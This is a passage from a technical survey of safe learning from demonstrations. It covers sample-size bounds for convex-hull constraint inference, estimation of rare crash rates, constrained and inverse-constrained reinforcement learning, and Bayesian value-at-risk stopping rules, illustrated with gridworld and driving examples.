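Lindner and colleagues print a different formula, d·ln(qk/δ)/(2ε²(1 − γ)), where d is the number of features. Their proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which involves the square of the largest effect each recording can have, but the printed step omits the squares. The printed bound fails in a simple case. If a single feature is on throughout half of all runs and off throughout the rest, and γ = 0.99, one recording overstates the expected total by 50 with probability ½. Under the bound, an overstatement of 10 or more has probability at most 0.14.

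The corrected formula requires about 48,400 recordings per demonstrator with four limits, 200 demonstrators, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of one percentage point of discounted time, whereas the printed formula requires about 1,900 with four features at γ = 0.99.

The number of demonstrators appears in the formula because the hull depends on the most extreme estimates. Suppose every driver tailgates on 4% of steps, the limit is 5%, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The highest of ten estimates is 5.5% on average, and the highest of 200 is 6.7%. A learner that gains from tailgating will do it as often as the hull allows and break the limit. Each estimate is unbiased, but the upper edge of the hull is biased upwards. This bias grows with the number of drivers and shrinks as more recordings of each driver are added.

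To limit the number of constraints, the program builds the hull step by step, always adding the demonstrator furthest outside it. This favours the estimates with the largest errors, although it doesn't make the hull wider than one built from all the demonstrators.

An alternative is the guaranteed hull, which contains only the points that are in the hull for all values of the true µᵢ within their confidence regions. With estimates of 1% and 4% and a margin of one percentage point on each, it runs from 2% to 3%. With a margin of two percentage points, it is empty. The guaranteed hull restores exact safety with high probability, but it takes a lot of computation when there are many features and may leave the learner with no permitted policy.

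### Gridworlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues first tested the method on 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells. Four constraints limited how often the agent could visit ten of the grid's cells. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and repeated each test with 100 random seeds. Linear programming solves these grids exactly, so the tests provide little evidence about estimation error.

The convex hull method always returned safe policies and approached the best safe return as demonstrators were added. All three versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning violated the constraints, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards. An idealized imitator that picked the best of the demonstrators' own policies matched the hull method until the dynamics changed. It then became unsafe, because a policy can collect different features once its actions have different effects.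 The hull stayed valid because it limits the features a policy collects, whatever the dynamics.

The other test used a simulated four-way junction. The true limits allowed the car to speed on at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car on 20%, be off the road on 10% and be in a collision on 5%. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers that had different preferences for speed and steering and were optimized under these limits. Lindner and colleagues ran five seeds per setting.

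Every policy that the search found inside the hull was safe, and returns were high with about 200 demonstrations. When the hull was small, the search sometimes found no policy, and the car fell back on a controller that waits before the junction and receives no reward. Crashes also reduced the reward, and the inverse reinforcement learning policies mostly avoided them but ignored the speed limit and the required distance. In another test, the drivers only turned left or right, and the learner had to go straight. The hull method did this safely, while the imitator performed much worse. The hull method was also safe when the other cars became more aggressive, but the imitator was unsafe.

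These results support the method when hazards are frequent and the demonstrator is simulated and safe by construction. The collision limit is also very loose for real traffic, since a car in contact with another on one step in 25 would still satisfy it.

### Late hazards and unsafe drivers

Truncating demonstrations can make the hull too strict or too loose. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the discounted weight, so if demonstrations are cut off there, a driver who tailgates on 4% of steps appears to do so on 2.5%. If the learner's µ covers an endless run, the learner has to tailgate less than the driver, which is safe. But if the rule is to keep the headlights on at least 90% of the time, drivers who keep them on 90% to 100% of the time appear to do so only 57% to 63% of the time, and the hull then accepts a learner who keeps them on only 60% of the time.

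Cutting the learner's runs at 100 steps as well removes this mismatch but leaves out everything that happens afterward. If drivers brake for a steep descent at step 150, their recordings omit both the descent and the braking, so a learner that never brakes can look the same as the drivers.

Discounting also gives less weight to late hazards, even in complete recordings. A crash at step 200 that ends the trip adds 0.13 to the discounted collision total, compared with 1 for a crash at the start. A designer who cares about the chance of crashing at any time should count crashes without a discount.

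An unsafe demonstrator invalidates the first step of the proof. The hull is especially sensitive to unsafe demonstrators because it uses extremes. If 199 drivers tailgate on 4% of steps and one does so on 12%, the average rises by only 0.04 percentage points, but the hull extends to 12%. The risk of including an unsafe demonstrator grows with the number of demonstrators. If each has a 1% chance of being unsafe, a group of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Lindner and colleagues name the need for safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

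### A hundred trips without a crash

It is hard to check that demonstrators are safe when the hazard is rare. If 1% of trips end in a crash, the probability that 100 independent trips contain no crash is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Recordings without a crash may therefore come from drivers who crash far too often.

With 95% confidence, 100 crash-free trips show only that the crash rate is below about 3%. This limit is the rate p at which 100 trips would all be crash-free 5% of the time, so (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 and p = 2.95%. For n crash-free trips the limit is roughly 3/n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 trips, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The usual standard error is useless here because it is zero when no trip has a crash. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid but loose limit of 12%.

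The effect on the hull depends on how the trips are divided among drivers. If no driver crashed, every corner of the hull has a collision total of zero. Any realistic learner has some chance of crashing, but one that crashes on 1% of trips will still pass a test of 50 simulated trips 61% of the time. If 200 drivers record one trip each and at least one crashes, that driver's estimated crash rate is 100%, and the hull includes a policy that crashes on every trip. With a true crash rate of 1%, this happens in 87% of data sets. Pooling the trips gives a sensible average, but the hull requires a separate estimate for each driver, and pooling is valid only if the drivers behave alike.

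The 3/n limit doesn't hold if someone has filtered out the crashes, as in the blind-bend example.

### When the limits are known

Estimation error does less harm if the designer already knows the safety limits and needs to infer only the reward. In constrained inverse reinforcement learning, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) search for the reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal among policies that satisfy known constraints. The learner then optimizes that reward under the same constraints, so a poor µ̂ can lower its return but can't make it unsafe, at least when the constraints and dynamics are exact.

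Their finite-sample theorem applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Let R be the largest absolute value of any feature. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value is within ε of the demonstrator's if there are

N = (32R²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ) recordings of length T = ln(ε/8R)/ln γ,

both rounded up. Values here are multiplied by 1 − γ and include any bonus for randomness.

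The constants are chosen so that N recordings keep the sampling error in every feature within ε/4, and T steps keep the error from cutting recordings short within ε/8. Each error can count twice, as in Syed and Schapire's guarantee, so the total stays below ε.

With 15 features, R = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the theorem requires 20,471 recordings of 437 steps each. Halving ε raises the number of recordings to about 82,000 but their length only to 505 steps. With 64 features and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 25,000 recordings, because the number of features appears only inside a logarithm. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator is optimal among the policies the constraints allow.

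Ignoring known limits distorts the inferred reward. In one of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's examples, the demonstrator values action B two units more than A but may take B at most 75% of the time. A maximum entropy fit without the limit treats the 75% as if the demonstrator had chosen it freely, and infers a difference of only 1.1. If the limit is later removed, the true reward leads to B 88% of the time, but the inferred reward still leads to B only 75% of the time.

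Recovering every reward that fits the demonstrator is much harder than finding one that works. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves that recovering them all takes, in the worst case, on the order of H³SA/ε² · (ln(1/δ) + S) samples for S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. Doubling the horizon therefore requires eight times as many samples, even though the learner can query the demonstrator and the environment in any state.

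### Learning from what the demonstrator passes up

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually assumes a known reward and infers the limits from opportunities for reward that the demonstrator didn't take. The standard model is the maximum entropy distribution over paths with the forbidden paths removed.

Suppose a shortcut earns 10 and a detour earns 8, and that, with the randomness the model assumes, a driver free to choose would take the shortcut 88% of the time. Without a rule against the shortcut, the chance that ten recordings would all show the detour is less than one in a billion. The absence of a behaviour can therefore be strong evidence of a rule against it, provided that the known reward predicts the behaviour. The same ten recordings provide no evidence about a hazard that would bring the driver no benefit. If the shortcut has a toll that the assumed reward leaves out,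 the program will infer a rule that doesn't exist.

The method in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose how confident to be that the learned limit is at least as strict as the true one. It uses a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability, for the chance that a trajectory is acceptable. At 90% confidence, the program uses the value that this chance exceeds with probability 90%. With ten observations in favour and none against, that value is 0.81, and with 100 it is 0.98. Few demonstrations therefore produce a strict limit and a policy that earns little reward. If the reward is lower than the user requires, the program requests more demonstrations.

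In this method, a neural network produces these counts by comparing a trajectory with each demonstration, so the stated confidence is reliable only if those comparisons are accurate. The method also assumes that the experts are optimal.

Methods that infer safety limits from demonstrations often have to try out forbidden behaviour during training, or need recordings of it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that does neither. If a demonstrator has done as well as the limits allow, any small change that would raise the reward must break a limit. The method therefore learns a local model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, and treats these as examples of violations without carrying them out. In simulated robot tasks,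 it recovered constraints better and led to safer policies than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

The hull is valid even if the demonstrator is clumsy, as long as they are safe, but Zhang and colleagues need a demonstrator who is locally optimal. If a driver is slow out of habit, their program may treat driving faster as forbidden. Lindner and colleagues show that if the demonstrators are also optimal, some policies outside the hull must be unsafe, because a demonstrator would have preferred them had they been allowed. The safety of the remaining policies is undetermined.

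Even a well-fitted limit may not be the rule the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not only the failures. For example, a safe driver never hits a wall or approaches one too fast to stop. Neither situation appears in the recordings, so the learned limit forbids both. This is useful for the same car, but a safe approach speed depends on the brakes, so the limit can be wrong for another vehicle.

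*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates the whole set of costs that explain the expert's behavior, rather than selecting one. It bounds the error in this set by the errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy, so µ̂ does not appear directly in the bound.

### Bounds that don't depend on the worst reward

Brown and Niekum's Bayesian method, which needed so many fewer demonstrations than Syed and Schapire's bound, asks how badly a given policy could do under rewards that are plausible in light of the recorded actions:

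1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior distribution, which favours rewards under which the recorded actions have high value.
2. For each reward, compute how much the policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and read off a high percentile.

The percentile is called the value at risk. To allow for the limited number of draws, the program moves slightly further up the list. With 1,000 draws, a 95% confidence bound on the 95th percentile is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th. (This calculation treats the draws as independent, but the program generates them with a Markov chain, so consecutive draws resemble each other.)

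Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight features and γ = 0.9. Each demonstration lasted 100 steps, and the policy came from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

| | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |

These tests met the method's assumptions almost perfectly, since the demonstrator was optimal and the true rewards came from the same kind of distribution as the program's prior. In the test with 20% random actions, a confidence setting of 50 was too high, while settings between about 1 and 10 kept the bounds accurate. Choosing this setting requires some knowledge of how reliable the demonstrator is.

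The method can learn about a hazard that never occurs in the recordings. For example, a driver who repeatedly changes lanes to avoid other cars gives evidence that collisions are bad. In the driving test where the worst-case comparison of µ ranked the safe policy last, the value-at-risk bounds ranked the policies correctly, with 0.85 for the safe policy, 1.09 for the one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for the one that tried to hit them. But if the driver never comes near a hazard, the posterior stays close to the prior, which then determines the bound.

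The bound can also make a policy more careful. In one small grid, a single demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones but not by how much. The most likely reward made them only slightly worse, so the resulting policy would cross them. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, keeping the changes that most reduced the value at risk, and the new policy avoided the red cells.

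Short recordings don't bias the method in the way they bias µ̂, because the method evaluates each recorded action separately and computes long-run values from the dynamics. Missing steps widen the posterior, but the method doesn't treat them as steps in which nothing happened.

### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues turn the bound into a stopping rule. The robot asks for more demonstrations until the value at risk, as a fraction of the gap between an optimal policy and a random one, falls below a chosen threshold. On 5×5 grids with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. A demonstration in their discrete tasks is a single correct action in a randomly chosen state. These counts therefore represent less data than they seem to and aren't directly comparable with those for other methods.

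They compared the Bayesian stopping rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the learned policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the second stops when the policy agrees with demonstrations held back for testing. In simulation, the first often stopped too early on discrete tasks, because a policy can stay the same when successive demonstrations carry similar information. The second was about as accurate as the Bayesian rule but needed more demonstrations.

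Eleven people then taught a simulated robot in a gridworld and a driving task, with a threshold of 0.3. The Bayesian rule stopped after they had demonstrated 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task. The rule that waits for a stable policy needed 45% and 69%, and the one with held-back demonstrations needed 64% and 60%. People's ratings of the final policies didn't differ significantly between the rules.

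About 14% of the participants' demonstrations in the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. In a separate simulation, the rate at which the robot wrongly declared that it had seen enough stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. This suggests that the method can tolerate occasional slips, but it doesn't show that it can tolerate systematic mistakes.

The robot can also choose where to ask for help. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to select queries. Trinh and colleagues apply the idea by asking the demonstrator for the action in the state with the highest value at risk, which reduced the number of demonstrated states by about 13%. Another variant stops once the robot is confident that it outperforms an existing policy by a chosen margin. It needed demonstrations in about two-thirds of the states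 in the discrete tasks.

A threshold on lost value can still be too coarse for a rare hazard. Suppose only crashes matter, the best policy never crashes, and a random policy crashes on every trip. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips then has a normalized loss of 0.1, which was the strictest threshold Trinh and colleagues tested. Limiting the crash rate to 1% would require a threshold of 0.01.
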